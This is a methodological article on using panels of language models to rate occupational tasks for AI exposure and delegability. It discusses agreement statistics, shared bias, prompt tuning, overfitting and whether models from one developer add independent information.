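Most task ratings have ordered levels, such as 0 to 5 or L0 to L3. For these, the checklist favours weighted kappa or another statistic that accounts for the order, and correlations are no longer redundant. A table of counts is just as useful here. For models A and C, it would show that every score from C is one level above A's.

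Authors should also report choices that affect an agreement figure but aren't visible in it, such as how they handled refusals and unusable answers, and how often these occurred. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño retried failed calls up to five times, then left the task out for that model. This excluded three tasks for Haiku and none for Sonnet. Authors should also say which answers they pooled. If raters have a kappa of 0.9 on a common, easy question and 0.2 on a rare, hard one, pooling all the answers gives about 0.85, while averaging the two kappas gives 0.55. Pooling capability and risk ratings could hide weak agreement on one of them in the same way.

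Finally, an agreement figure needs a confidence interval. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest the bootstrap, which recomputes the statistic on many random resamples of the data. They advise resampling whole groups of related judgements, since one misreading can affect several of them. For task ratings, the natural group is the occupation.

### What a rating is made of

None of these statistics uses the true value of a task, so they can't measure how far the raters are from it. Henseke and colleagues make this explicit by writing each rating as a sum:

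rating = true value + shared bias + the rater's systematic deviation + leftover error

*Shared bias* is the error that all raters make in the same way on a task. *Systematic deviation* is one model's tendency to deviate in a consistent way, which other models from the same developer or of the same version may share. *Leftover error* is specific to one model and one task, and includes random variation between runs. An example with invented ratings of a single task shows how the three parts add up.

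| | True value | Shared bias | Systematic deviation | Leftover error | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 2.0 | +1.0 | −0.5 | +0.2 | 2.7 |
| Second model | 2.0 | +1.0 | +0.4 | −0.3 | 3.1 |
| Third model | 2.0 | +1.0 | +0.1 | +0.1 | 3.2 |

The researcher sees only the last column, where the three ratings lie within half a point of each other. Their average is 3.0, which is one point too high. The deviations and leftover errors cancel exactly here only because of the numbers chosen. In a real panel, their effect on the average shrinks gradually as the number of raters grows.

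Averaging repeated runs of the same model reduces only the random part of the leftover error. If a model rates a task oddly but consistently, the odd rating will appear in every run. The random part also tends to be small. Henseke and colleagues ran two models five times each, and the consistency ICC between runs was 0.96 for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 0.89 for GPT-4o. With random sampling turned off, GPT-4o's ranking correlated with the sampled runs at 0.91 on average, about as well as the sampled runs correlated with each other (0.90).

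Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño got similar results when they had each of their models rate 100 tasks twice, with a quadratic-weighted kappa of 0.97 for Sonnet and 0.88 for Haiku. They also found an error that identical reruns would not have revealed. The interface they used normally includes instructions that describe the model as a coding agent with tools, and these raised the average delegability level from 1.33 to 1.64. Agreement between ratings with and without the instructions was only 0.70. High agreement between reruns therefore shows only that a model gives consistent ratings under one set of instructions.

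Adding different models averages out more, because each has its own quirks and tendency to score high or low. Adding models from other developers helps with deviations that one developer's models share. On a panel from a single developer, every rater has such a deviation, so it behaves like shared bias until a model from another developer makes it visible. In Henseke and colleagues' data, the consistency ICC between models from different developers was 0.76, well below the figures for reruns, though versions from one developer can differ as much.

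Shared bias survives all of this. The average of *k* ratings is

average = true value + shared bias + (sum of the raters' deviations and leftover errors ÷ k)

As *k* grows, the last term shrinks towards zero and the first two stay the same. Comparing the models' ratings with each other can't reveal the shared bias, because subtracting one rating from another cancels both the true value and the bias, leaving only the difference between the models' individual errors.

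### From one rater to nine

We can use the same model to calculate how much a larger panel improves reliability. The common part of a score is everything the raters share (true value plus shared bias), and the error is everything else. If a single rater's scores have total variance 1 and reliability *r*, the common part has variance *r* and the error has variance 1 − *r*.

Averaging *k* raters leaves the common part unchanged. If their errors are independent and equally large, the variance of the average error is (1 − *r*)/*k*. The reliability of the average is then the common part's share of what remains:

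reliability of k raters = r ÷ [r + (1 − r)/k]

Multiplying top and bottom by *k* gives the Spearman-Brown formula:

reliability of k raters = k·r ÷ [1 + (k − 1)·r]

In the nine-model panel of Henseke and colleagues, the variance between the rated items, each an activity in an occupational group, is 0.0376. The variance due to raters is 0.0125. A single rater's reliability is therefore 0.0376 ÷ 0.0501 = 0.75, in the stricter sense that counts differences in level as error. For nine raters, the formula gives

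(9 × 0.75) ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.75) = 6.75 ÷ 7 = 0.96

Three raters reach 0.90, and the next six add only 0.06. The formula assumes that the raters are interchangeable, which is doubtful for a panel with several models from one developer.

Spearman-Brown can also help spot unfair comparisons. In *M-GATE*, the average of three models' grades correlated at 0.78 with the average of three people's grades. The paper describes this as at least as high as the agreement among the people, but that agreement, about 0.71, was measured between pairs of individuals rather than between averages. By the formula, the average of three people's grades should correlate with the average from three similar people at (3 × 0.71) ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.71) = 0.88. The models matched the human average less well than a second group of people probably would have.

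The 0.96 means that another nine models of the same kind, given the same prompt, would produce nearly the same averages, but those averages could still be inaccurate. If half of the 0.0376 were shared bias unrelated to the true values, reliability would still be 0.75 for one rater and 0.96 for nine. But the truth would account for only 38% of the variance in one rater's scores and 48% of the variance in the nine-model average, and adding more raters could not raise that share above 50%.

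A bias of the same size on every task would be even harder to notice. If all nine models overrated every task by one point, the variances and the order of the tasks would not change.

High reliability still matters because reliability limits how accurate the scores can be. The truth can explain at most 96% of the variance in the averages and at most 75% of the variance in a single rater's scores. If the models disagreed widely, most of them could not be accurate, but agreement between them doesn't show that they are.

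### Where shared bias could come from

Henseke and colleagues suspect that training text contributes to the agreement between the models. That text probably includes research and policy writing about which jobs AI will affect, so a rating may partly repeat prevailing opinion. The paper by Eloundou and colleagues, public since March 2023, is one example of this writing. A model that rates a paralegal's tasks as highly exposed may have based its rating on what the tasks involve, or it may be repeating claims from many articles about paralegals and AI. Nine models trained on the same articles could agree in either case.

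Prevailing opinion may be correct, in which case a model that repeats it gives the right rating. Henseke and colleagues therefore treat shared bias as a possibility, and say they cannot establish from their panel whether it exists or how large it is.

Newer models have also had more chance to train on text about what people already do with AI, so their ratings may partly reflect use instead of the capability they are meant to measure. Researchers can test for this by comparing them with older models, which were trained on less of this text. Henseke and colleagues checked whether an activity's share of conversations with Claude predicted a newer model's rating after controlling for an older model's rating of the same activity. It clearly did in one of six comparisons, between Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They can't say whether this was because the newer Gemini had trained on reports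 of use or because it was better at assessing the work.

Models on a panel may also agree because they all read the same prompt. If a task statement omits that a licensed professional must sign the result, the models may all miss it. James points out that oversimplified or biased guidelines can produce high agreement by themselves. For example, raters told to give every task a 3 would reach perfect exact agreement, but their ratings would provide no information about the tasks.

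Human raters can share biases too. James warns that experts with similar backgrounds may agree closely and overlook other views, so comparing models with people reveals a bias only if the people don't share it. The index by Henseke and colleagues correlates at 0.76 with the 2023 scores based on human labels and at 0.75 with those based on GPT-4's labels. This is reassuring, because an index that mostly reflected a bias peculiar to language models should be closer to GPT-4's scores. But GPT-4 used nearly the same rubric as the people, and its version had been tuned to match human labels. A bias from the rubric, or from opinions reflected in both human and model ratings, could produce the same two correlations.

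## Does tuning the prompt for agreement make the ratings more accurate?

When the models on a panel disagree, a researcher can rewrite the prompt until they agree more. This often works, because a model's ratings depend a good deal on the prompt. Whether the ratings also become more accurate depends on why the models disagreed. If the cause was a vague term, defining it can bring the ratings closer to each other and to the right answer. But if the task is hard to judge, wording that steers every model to the same rating hides that difficulty and can make the ratings less accurate.

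### How far a prompt moves the ratings

Rerunning an unchanged prompt shows how much ratings vary by chance, which gives a baseline for judging the effect of a new prompt. When Henseke and colleagues reworded their prompt, the consistency of a single rating was 0.845, lower than in their reruns but higher than the 0.76 between models from different developers. Rewording therefore affected the ratings more than chance did, but less than switching developers.

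Changing the format can affect the ratings more than changing the wording. The table compares several changes, each tested by having the same model rate the same items again. The statistics differ, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

| Study | What changed | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Henseke and colleagues | Nothing (reruns of Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o) | 0.962 and 0.891 (consistency ICC) |
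| Henseke and colleagues | Wording of the prompt | 0.845 (consistency ICC) |
| Henseke and colleagues | One label instead of probabilities | 0.57 (rank correlation) |
| Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño | Nothing (reruns of Sonnet and Haiku) | 0.97 and 0.88 (weighted kappa) |
| Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño | 25 tasks per call instead of one (Sonnet and Haiku) | 0.60 and 0.56 (weighted kappa) |
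| Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño | Opening text that calls the model a coding agent (Sonnet and Haiku) | 0.60 and 0.76 (weighted kappa) |

The 0.57 probably overstates the effect of the answer format, because the single-label version also reverted to the original 2023 rubric. The batching result has no such complication. A model that sees 25 tasks together may rate them against each other instead of against the rubric, though the pilot couldn't show whether this explains the result. A researcher who considered only the cost of batching might easily miss its effect on the ratings.

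Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño sent their prompts through Claude Code, Anthropic's command-line tool for programmers, which comes with default text that many researchers would never look at. For the index, they replaced this text with one line that calls the model an expert rater of occupational tasks. For the last row, they restored the default text and had both models rate 1,500 of the tasks again with the same rubric. The share of tasks that Sonnet rated as at least partly delegable (L2 or above) rose from 37.6% to 56.8%. With the one-line replacement, Haiku's share was 54.9%, so restoring the default text changed Sonnet's result slightly more than switching to Haiku would have.

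Eloundou and colleagues had already reported that GPT-4's labels changed with the wording of the rubric, the order of the prompt, the presence of examples, the amount of detail and the definitions of key terms. They add that, because of this sensitivity, revising the prompt after checking the labels on a small set of tasks could bring them closer to the rubric's intended meaning.

Reruns are not always as stable as those in the table, so each project needs to check even the baseline. Henseke and colleagues report that the developers of the UK Standard Skills Classification, at the government agency Skills England, revised their scoring after repeated runs of the same prompts gave significantly different scores.

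### Agreement with whom?

A researcher can tune a prompt to make the models agree with each other or with people. Tuning for agreement between models is much cheaper because it needs no human labels. Tuning for agreement with people at least compares the models with something other than each other, but the result can only be as good as the human labels. Eloundou and colleagues tuned GPT-4's rubric to bring its ratings closer to those of people who knew AI well but knew little about most of the occupations. If those people overrated how much a model could help a paralegal, a prompt that brought GPT-4 closer to their ratings would make it overrate this too.

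Chawla and colleagues write that they did "extensive prompt tuning to maximize agreement among the 6 models", but they don't report how many prompts they tried, which tasks they used, which agreement statistic they used, or how much agreement improved. Their appendices contain the final prompt and its four worked examples but no earlier version. A reader therefore can't tell whether the tuning made the question clearer or just narrowed the range of answers.

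The choice of models can also raise agreement. The team tried models from the Mistral and Phi families but left them out because they were less reliable at giving clear ratings grounded in the task. That may well be right, but without figures it is hard to tell whether their ratings were unclear or just different from the other models' ratings. Putka and colleagues dropped two Mistral models because badly formatted answers left many ratings missing, a reason that is easier to check.

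After tuning, the models' average risk scores still differ by up to 1.41 points, while their average reward scores differ by at most 0.47. The smaller gap for reward could reflect real agreement about what AI can do, or a prompt that worked better on reward than on risk. Scores from before the tuning would help distinguish these explanations.

The tuning also weakens one of the paper's robustness checks. Chawla and colleagues use the standard deviation across models to test whether risk still exceeds reward in the most dangerous occupations. If the tuning succeeded, it reduced that standard deviation and made the test easier to pass. The standard deviation measures how much six models differ under a prompt chosen to make them agree, and they might differ more under another reasonable prompt.

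### A worked example

Suppose experts rate four tasks 1, 2, 4 and 5 for how much time AI saves. Three models rate the same tasks under three prompts. Prompt A doesn't specify which AI system to imagine, so the models sometimes assume a weaker system than the experts had in mind and sometimes a stronger one. Prompt B adds an instruction to stay near the middle of the scale unless the case is clear. Prompt C instead describes the AI system the experts had in mind.

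| | Prompt A | Prompt B | Prompt C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 1, 2, 3, 5 | 3, 3, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 4, 5 |
| Second model | 2, 2, 4, 4 | 3, 3, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 4, 4 |
| Third model | 1, 3, 5, 5 | 3, 3, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 4, 5 |
| Exact agreement between pairs | 25% | 100% | 83% |
| Mean error of a single rating | 0.42 | 1.25 | 0.08 |
| Mean error of the models' average | 0.25 | 1.25 | 0.08 |

Each prompt gives 12 comparisons, because three pairs of models are compared on four tasks. Under prompt A, the two models' ratings match in only three of them. The error for each rating is its absolute difference from the experts' rating. Under prompt A, these errors total 5 points across 12 ratings, for an average of 5/12, or 0.42.

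Prompt B produces perfect agreement but triples the error. Correcting for chance wouldn't reveal the problem, since kappa is also 1 when raters never disagree and use more than one score. The rank correlation with the experts' scores might even look reassuring at 0.77, because the one task scored above the others under prompt B is also the experts' highest.

Under prompt A, the models err in different directions, so averaging their ratings reduces the error from 0.42 to 0.25. Under prompt B, all three models make the same mistake, so the average is as wrong as any single rating. Tuning the prompt for agreement has turned individual errors, which averaging can reduce, into a shared bias.

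Prompt C improves both agreement and accuracy. The disagreement under prompt A came from missing information, and prompt C supplied it. But a researcher who chose the prompt by agreement alone would choose B, since 100% is higher than 83%.

We can also work out how little shared bias it takes to cancel the benefit of tuning. Suppose that a panel of *k* models starts with no shared bias and that each model's errors are independent, with standard deviation *s*. The mean squared error of their average is then

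error before tuning = s² ÷ k

If a new prompt removes all the disagreement but shifts every rating by the same amount *b*, the mean squared error becomes *b*². The new prompt makes the average worse whenever

b > s ÷ √k

Chawla and colleagues report the standard deviation of the six models' risk scores for each computer occupation, and the median is 0.68. On these assumptions, the break-even point is 0.68 ÷ √6, or 0.28. A prompt that brought all six models into perfect agreement would make their average less accurate if it moved them more than 0.28 points in the wrong direction. Averaging already removes most of the independent error, so tuning can improve accuracy only a little more and can easily reduce it by a larger amount. The case for tuning is stronger with a single rater, where the break-even point would be 0.68.

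### The same pattern in real ratings

In the test of the coding-agent text, the models' ratings moved closer to each other and further from human ratings. People had also rated 300 of the 1,500 tasks, without seeing the models' scores.

| | Neutral text | Coding-agent text |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet: tasks at L2 or above | 37.6% | 56.8% |
| Haiku: tasks at L2 or above | 54.9% | 56.2% |
| Gap between the two models | 17.3 points | 0.6 points |
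| Sonnet's agreement with the human rating (weighted kappa) | 0.85 | 0.61 |
| Haiku's agreement with the human rating (weighted kappa) | 0.79 | 0.75 |

Under the coding-agent text, both models agreed less with people, and agreement fell a lot for Sonnet, which had been the closer of the two. But the two models gave almost the same overall share, so anyone tuning the prompt to make those shares match would have kept the text.

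Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño compare the models' totals under the coding-agent text but don't report whether the models agreed more often on individual tasks. A coauthor led the human rating, which is also not the true value. It put 45.7% of its 300 tasks at L2 or above, between the two figures for Sonnet, so the neutral text may have made Sonnet too strict. Still, a smaller gap between models clearly did not show, in this case, which text gave ratings closer to people's.

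### Telling a clarification from a nudge

Without expert ratings, a researcher can't calculate the errors in the worked example, but can still check how widely the scores vary across tasks. The models' average scores range from 1.33 to 4.67 under prompt A and from 1 to 4.67 under prompt C, but only from 3 to 4 under prompt B. If agreement rises while the scores bunch together, the prompt may be making the models less able to tell tasks apart.

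Some of the ratings in Chawla and colleagues' study are bunched together. Grok-4's reward scores average 3.95 with a standard deviation of 0.39, compared with 0.89 for Qwen, so Grok-4 scores most tasks close to 4. If all six models used the scale this way, their ratings would rarely be far apart, however well or poorly they understood the work. Grok-4 may rate tasks this way under any prompt, and only the ratings from before the tuning could show whether the prompt had narrowed them.

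A few tasks with obvious answers are a second check on the prompt. Nobody expects a text-only model to carry a filing cabinet, so if a prompt leads every model to rate this task a 3, the prompt has failed even though the models agree. Such tasks catch gross errors but are little help in judging the ratings of harder cases in the middle of the scale, where most disagreement occurs.

The researcher can also check whether the edit clarifies the task. In the backup task, where the six models' ratings differed, Qwen assumed that a human approves every suggestion. A line stating whether this is true would remove a real ambiguity. An instruction to choose 3 when unsure would only make the scores more alike.

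Even a good clarification narrows the question. If the prompt specifies that a human approves every backup command, the rating no longer applies to a company that lets an agent run backups overnight. The models' earlier disagreement had at least pointed to this difference between workplaces. Rating the task twice, once for each arrangement, would keep that information and still give the models a clear question.

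### Tuning towards experts at O*NET

Putka and colleagues documented each step of tuning a prompt towards expert ratings of O*NET's work styles. They wanted to know how much each of the 21 styles helps or hinders performance in an occupation. The procedure would carry over to rating AI capability or risk, but its accuracy may not, since the work style ratings don't concern AI.

The team first had people rate 125 of the 923 occupations for which O*NET collected detailed data at the time. The sample roughly matched the full set in fields of work and required preparation. Five academics who study personality at work scored each style from −3 (very detrimental to performance) to +3 (very beneficial). Eight trained O*NET analysts rated the same occupations for comparison.

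The experts' rating process was also partly tuned for agreement. They rated three occupations, discussed their largest disagreements, rated 22 more and discussed those, and then rated the other 100 independently. They also persuaded the team to change the instructions, for example by leaving out minor tasks that the experts found distracting. Afterwards, the team discarded a rating when one expert was at least two points away from the average of the others, which happened for 16.2% of the 2,625 combinations of style and occupation.

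Discussion and the removal of outliers raise agreement among people, much as prompt tuning raises it among models. The risk is also similar, because the outlier may be right. Discussion has the advantage that an expert can explain a score and change the others' minds. After the cleaning, the five experts' average score had a reliability of 0.84, and the team used that average as the standard for judging every other method.

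They then compared 22 ways of producing the ratings without new surveys. Nine used links that experts had previously drawn between work styles and job activities or conditions. One was a regression on related O*NET measures, and the other 12 were prompts for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The table shows each group's correlation with the experts' ratings across the 125 occupations, averaged over the 21 styles.

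| Method | Mean correlation with experts |
|---|---|
| Nine formulas from existing links | 0.38–0.56 |
| Regression on three related measures per style | 0.71 |
| Four prompts without examples | 0.69–0.70 |
| Four prompts with example occupations at low, middle and high levels | 0.77 |
| Three variants with a shorter scale, two of them also asking for step-by-step reasoning | 0.73–0.75 |
| Prompt with examples spread along the scale for each style | 0.82 |
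| The same prompt, averaged over three models with three runs each | 0.84 |

Adding the job's most important skills, its working conditions and the preparation it requires left the correlation at about 0.70. Asking the model to reason step by step didn't help either. The gains came from examples showing where experts had placed particular occupations on the scale. For attention to detail, the correlation was 0.57 with the simplest prompt, 0.77 with examples at three levels and 0.87 with examples along the whole scale.

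Models asked for a score from 1 to 7 tend to answer in whole numbers, while the average of five experts' scores can fall in between. The team therefore asked for a score from 5 to 35 and divided it by 5, so that a model could express a value such as 5.4.

The final method used two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B, and averaged nine ratings for each combination. The reliability of this average was 0.98, well above the experts' 0.84. But the models' average rating was higher than the experts' for all 21 styles, by a mean of 0.44 points on the seven-point scale. The main measure used to choose the prompt was correlation, which is unaffected by a constant difference between ratings, so the selection did little to favor a prompt that corrected this overrating.

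The team corrected the level of the ratings afterwards. They first used a power transformation to change the shape of the score distribution, then matched each style's mean and standard deviation to the experts'. After this calibration, an average of 82% of each style's ratings were within half a point of the experts'. The team calls the result a hybrid because it combines the models' ratings with corrections based on the experts' ratings.

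### When the prompt fits the test too well

The correlation of 0.84 is inflated because the prompt included approximate expert scores for some of the occupations the model was asked to rate. For each style, the prompt used between 17 and 36 of the 125 occupations as examples and placed them on the scale according to the experts' ratings.

Putka and colleagues recognised this and recalculated the correlations without the example occupations. The models' average correlation with the experts fell from 0.84 to 0.80. The average for the analysts, who had no such examples, fell only from 0.76 to 0.75 on the same smaller sets, so most of the models' drop probably came from losing the answers in the prompt rather than from the removal of easier occupations.

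| Work style | Models, all 125 occupations | Models, examples removed | Analysts, examples removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leadership orientation | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Attention to detail | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| Self-control | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Adaptability | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Humility | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| Dependability | 0.66 | 0.47 | 0.49 |

On the full sample, the models matched the experts better than the analysts did on all 21 styles. Without the examples, the models did better on 17 styles and worse on self-control, adaptability, humility and dependability. Low figures for dependability are partly unavoidable, because the experts rated it beneficial or very beneficial for 95% of occupations, which left few differences to predict.

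Even the 0.80 does not come from a completely independent test, because the team had also used the remaining occupations to choose between prompts and set the calibration. Using the same data to choose a method and to judge it leads to *overfitting*, where the method fits chance patterns in the sample that will not recur in new data. Overfitting grows with the number of prompts compared and shrinks with the number of labelled items. It was probably modest here because the team compared only 12 prompts on the full sample, and a lead of 0.05 averaged over 21 styles is unlikely to be luck alone.

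In a hypothetical case, a researcher tries 50 prompts on 40 tasks that experts have labelled. Every prompt would match the experts on 70% of tasks in the long run, but on only 40 tasks some will do better by luck. If the prompts' results are independent, the best of the 50 will match on about 85% of the tasks on average. The researcher picks that prompt and reports 85%, but it matches on only about 70% of the next thousand tasks. Real rewordings of a prompt tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks, which reduces this inflation but doesn't eliminate it.

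Automatic prompt optimisation does this search with software. A language model proposes new wordings, a program scores each one on labelled tasks, and the next round starts from the best. The researcher saves time and can test hundreds of prompts, but the winner's score becomes less trustworthy for the same reason as in the invented case. The program also selects only for what its score measures, so if the score is agreement between models, nothing in the search favours prompt C over prompt B.

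The usual protection is to keep some labelled items out of the tuning. With 125 occupations, a team could use 35 as examples in the prompt, 40 to choose between prompts and set the calibration, and the other 50 to test the final version once. For task ratings, all of an occupation's tasks should go in the same group, because having similar tasks in the tuning and test groups would make the test too easy. If the researcher looks at the test result and then changes the prompt, those 50 occupations are no longer held out.

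Chawla and colleagues kept the 609 tasks they analysed out of their worked examples, but they don't say whether they used those tasks to tune the prompt.

Testing on held-out tasks can show whether a gain in agreement was luck, but it can't make agreement a good measure of accuracy. Prompt B would produce high agreement on new tasks too, because it pushes every model towards the middle. A researcher who tested it only for agreement would conclude that the tuning had worked. To check accuracy, the held-out tasks need ratings from outside the panel, which tuning for agreement was meant to avoid collecting.

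The reliability of those outside ratings also limits what tuning can achieve. If the experts' average has a reliability of 0.84, even perfect ratings would correlate with it at only about √0.84, or 0.92. For attention to detail, the experts' reliability was 0.80, which puts the limit at 0.89. The models' correlation of 0.88 on the full sample almost reached that limit, but it fell to 0.83 once the examples were removed. A tuned prompt that comes this close to the limit on its own tuning data may be reproducing the experts' random errors along with their knowledge.

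### Freezing the prompt

A researcher can also keep adjusting a prompt until the final results look right, without measuring agreement. Fixing the prompt in advance prevents this. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño limited their pilot to 300 tasks, used it to check the output format, the cost and the way of calling the models, and then discarded its ratings. Before the main run, they publicly registered the rubric, the models and the planned tests, under a temporary embargo. They also recorded a digital fingerprint of the rubric file, and their scoring program would not start the main run if the file had changed.

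The team fixed the prompt before comparing Sonnet's ratings with the human raters', so it could not have chosen the wording to produce the agreement of 0.85. That makes the figure more credible than it would be after tuning. However, the models and the people applied the same rubric, so a flaw in it could still affect both.

Freezing a prompt prevents later adjustment but doesn't make the prompt good. If the team had registered the coding-agent text, the index would have been just as well protected, and Sonnet's agreement with people would have been 0.61. Registration also doesn't prevent every change of plan. The team replaced its registered design of three human raters on 1,500 tasks with the smaller human rating, but did so before opening the main results and published the reason.

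When several prompts are equally defensible, the researcher can freeze all of them and report the results for each, as Henseke and colleagues do with models. For example, a team could write three versions of a rubric that it considers equally faithful to the definition, run each on every task, and publish the range of results. A conclusion that holds under all three doesn't depend on one particular wording, though any bias the three versions share would remain.

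## Do models from the same family add anything to a panel?

Chawla and colleagues chose one model from each of six developers, explaining in an appendix that "Using variants within the same family does not add meaningful diversity." They don't say there which variants they tried, on which tasks, or how they measured diversity, and they give no supporting statistic. The claim may still be right, in which case some panels are less diverse than their number of models suggests. Five of the nine models that Henseke and colleagues use come from OpenAI, and both models in the delegability index of Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño come from Anthropic.

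An extra rater's errors may partly cancel the other raters' errors in the average, and its disagreement with them may reveal that a task is ambiguous. Both benefits depend on how much its errors differ from theirs.

### What a correlated rater is worth

The Spearman-Brown formula treats the raters' errors as independent. To drop that assumption, suppose each of *n* raters has errors with variance σ², and the errors of any two raters correlate at ρ. When we add up the *n* errors, the raters contribute *n*σ² to the variance of the sum, and the correlations between pairs contribute another *n*(*n* − 1)ρσ². Dividing by *n*² gives the variance for the average:

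error variance of the mean = σ² × [1 + (n − 1)ρ] ÷ n

With independent errors, this would be σ² ÷ n. Comparing the two gives the number of independent raters that would do equally well:

effective number of raters = n ÷ [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

Six raters whose errors correlate at 0.5 are worth 6 ÷ 3.5, or about 1.7, independent raters. Adding more of the same kind helps very little, because the effective number cannot exceed 1 divided by the correlation, which is 2 here.

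Under the same formula, adding a second rater whose errors correlate at 0.8 with the first rater's raises the effective number of raters to 1.11 and cuts the error variance by 10%. At a correlation of 0.4, the effective number is 1.43 and the error variance falls by 30%.

The same method applies to a mixed panel, using the average correlation over all pairs of models. In the invented example below, errors correlate at 0.8 within a family and 0.5 between families.

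| Panel | Average error correlation | Effective number of raters |
|---|---|---|
| Six models from one family | 0.80 | 1.20 |
| Six models, three from each of two families | 0.62 | 1.46 |
| Three models from three families | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| Six models from six families | 0.50 | 1.71 |

Three models from three families do slightly better than six models from two, at half the cost. Chawla and colleagues would be nearly right if real families behaved like this, but the result depends on the 0.8 the formula uses for the correlation between raters' errors. Agreement figures alone can't supply that number because they compare raters' scores, and two excellent raters have highly correlated scores because both are close to the truth.

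### Errors on questions with known answers

Researchers can measure error correlations directly on questions that have an answer key. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models on two public leaderboards and a résumé-screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If two models picked wrong answers at random on a four-option question, they would match a third of the time.

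Some of these matches probably come from questions with one tempting wrong option that would mislead people too, but the matches affect a panel in the same way whatever their cause.

Kim and colleagues found that models from the same developer, or with the same architecture, made more similar errors. They also found that larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their developers and architectures differed, so choosing one leading model from each developer does not ensure independent errors.

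Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. High accuracy alone produces agreement, since two models that are each right 95% of the time must agree on at least 90% of questions. Their measure therefore subtracts the agreement expected by chance given the models' accuracy, and it uses the probabilities the models give to the options as well as their final answers. By this measure, models' mistakes have become more similar as the models have become more capable.

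Replacing strong models with weaker ones whose errors are less correlated can make a panel less accurate, because the size of the errors matters as well as their correlation. Suppose two strong models have errors with a standard deviation of 0.5 points and a correlation of 0.7. The error variance of their average is 0.25 × 1.7 ÷ 2 = 0.21. For two weaker models with a standard deviation of 1 point and a correlation of 0.3, it is 1 × 1.3 ÷ 2 = 0.65, about three times as large.

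Both studies mainly use questions with settled answers. Rating a task means predicting what AI can do and applying a rubric that leaves room for interpretation, so the correlations may be quite different for task ratings.

### The claim tested on task ratings

Henseke and colleagues provide the most direct test, because their panel includes three generations of Google's Gemini, five OpenAI models and one model from the Chinese developer Z.AI. The table shows how consistently raters rank the 1,100 combinations of activity and occupation when the raters differ in one respect.

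| What differs between the raters | Consistency of one rater | Consistency of the set's average |
|---|---|---|
| Random variation (five runs of Gemini 1.5 Pro) | 0.962 | 0.992 |
| Random variation (five runs of GPT-4o) | 0.891 | 0.976 |
| Version, within OpenAI (five models) | 0.841 | 0.963 |
| Developer (three models) | 0.756 | 0.903 |
| Version, within Google (three models) | 0.745 | 0.897 |

Both rows for versions differ clearly from the rows for reruns, so models from one family are not near-copies of each other. The Google models differ from each other about as much as models from different developers do, while the OpenAI models are more alike.

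The reliability in the last column is a poor guide to choosing a panel. It is highest for five runs of one model and lower for models from three developers, partly because the sets differ in size but mainly because reruns share nearly all of their errors.

We can use these figures to estimate how many independent raters the five OpenAI models are equivalent to. Suppose 0.756 is the share of variance common to models from all developers. The OpenAI models have 0.841 in common, so 0.085 is specific to OpenAI and the remaining 0.159 to individual versions. The correlation between two OpenAI models' errors is then 0.085 ÷ 0.244 = 0.35, and the five models are equivalent to 5 ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.35) = 2.1 independent raters.

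That may be too low, because the 0.756 comes from one model per developer. Across all 36 pairs on the panel, the average rank correlation is 0.81. If we treat the consistency figures as rough averages for the 13 pairs within a family, the 23 pairs from different developers must also average about 0.81. Using 0.81 instead of 0.756 lowers the OpenAI error correlation to about 0.16 and makes the five models equivalent to 3.0 raters.

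On this evidence, the five OpenAI models are equivalent to two or three independent raters, and the three Google models show no sign of family-specific errors. These estimates leave out errors that every model on the panel shares. A bias common to the whole panel would raise every error correlation and lower every effective number of raters, whichever developers the models came from.

Henseke and colleagues also divide the variance due to raters, assigning 11% to the developer, 17% to the version within a developer, and 72% to neither. The first two shares appear to measure only constant differences in level, such as one developer's models scoring everything higher, so the 11% does not show that the developer hardly matters. If every Gemini model overrated writing and underrated teamwork, their average level might not change, and the pattern would be part of the 72%. The consistency figures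 are therefore better evidence about shared errors than this breakdown.

Another of their checks had a good chance of revealing a family effect. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro alone rate activities from an international survey of adult skills, which asks about different activities from the British one. They then tested how well each of the nine British rankings predicted the resulting scores for 84,560 workers in 22 countries. If quirks in Gemini 2.5 Pro's ratings carried over from one survey to the other, its own British ranking should have predicted best. It was the weakest of the nine, at 0.706 against 0.748 for the strongest. The average of the three Gemini models reached 0.756, and the average of the other six reached 0.767. These differences are about the size of the uncertainty in the estimates, so they don't show that Gemini models agree less with their own family, but there is no sign of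 a family advantage.

The families do differ in how their written reasons relate to their scores. DeepSeek V4 Flash, a model outside the panel, tagged the justifications for features such as references to things that AI could do. Each additional reference of this kind was associated with a score 0.10 to 0.19 higher (on a scale from 0 to 1) for the Gemini models and 0.02 to 0.05 higher for the OpenAI models. Models in a family may therefore justify their scores in similar ways without ranking the work similarly, and a researcher who read only the justifications could easily overestimate how similar their ratings are.

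The choice of version within a family can even change a study's findings. One analysis relates exposure to new job adverts in Britain after 2022, allowing for how easily each job can be done from home. Seven of the nine models give a clearly positive association. The two exceptions, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, come from different developers, and every other model in their families gives a positive result. Consider two panels, each with one model per developer:

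| Panel | Average estimate | Difference in new adverts between less and more exposed jobs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GLM 5.2 | 0.037 | about 4% |
| GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GLM 5.2 | 0.137 | about 15% |

Both panels follow the rule of one model per family, but one panel's estimate is almost four times the other's. A researcher with only one version from each developer could not detect this difference.

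### Older and newer versions

Ledingham and colleagues found even larger differences within a family in their UK Civil Service study. Their main panel had eight models from eight developers. They also had older versions of two of these models score the same 93,000 tasks from 10,000 vacancies.

| Models compared | Correlation of scores across roles |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B and its successor on the panel, Llama 4 Maverick | 0.54 |
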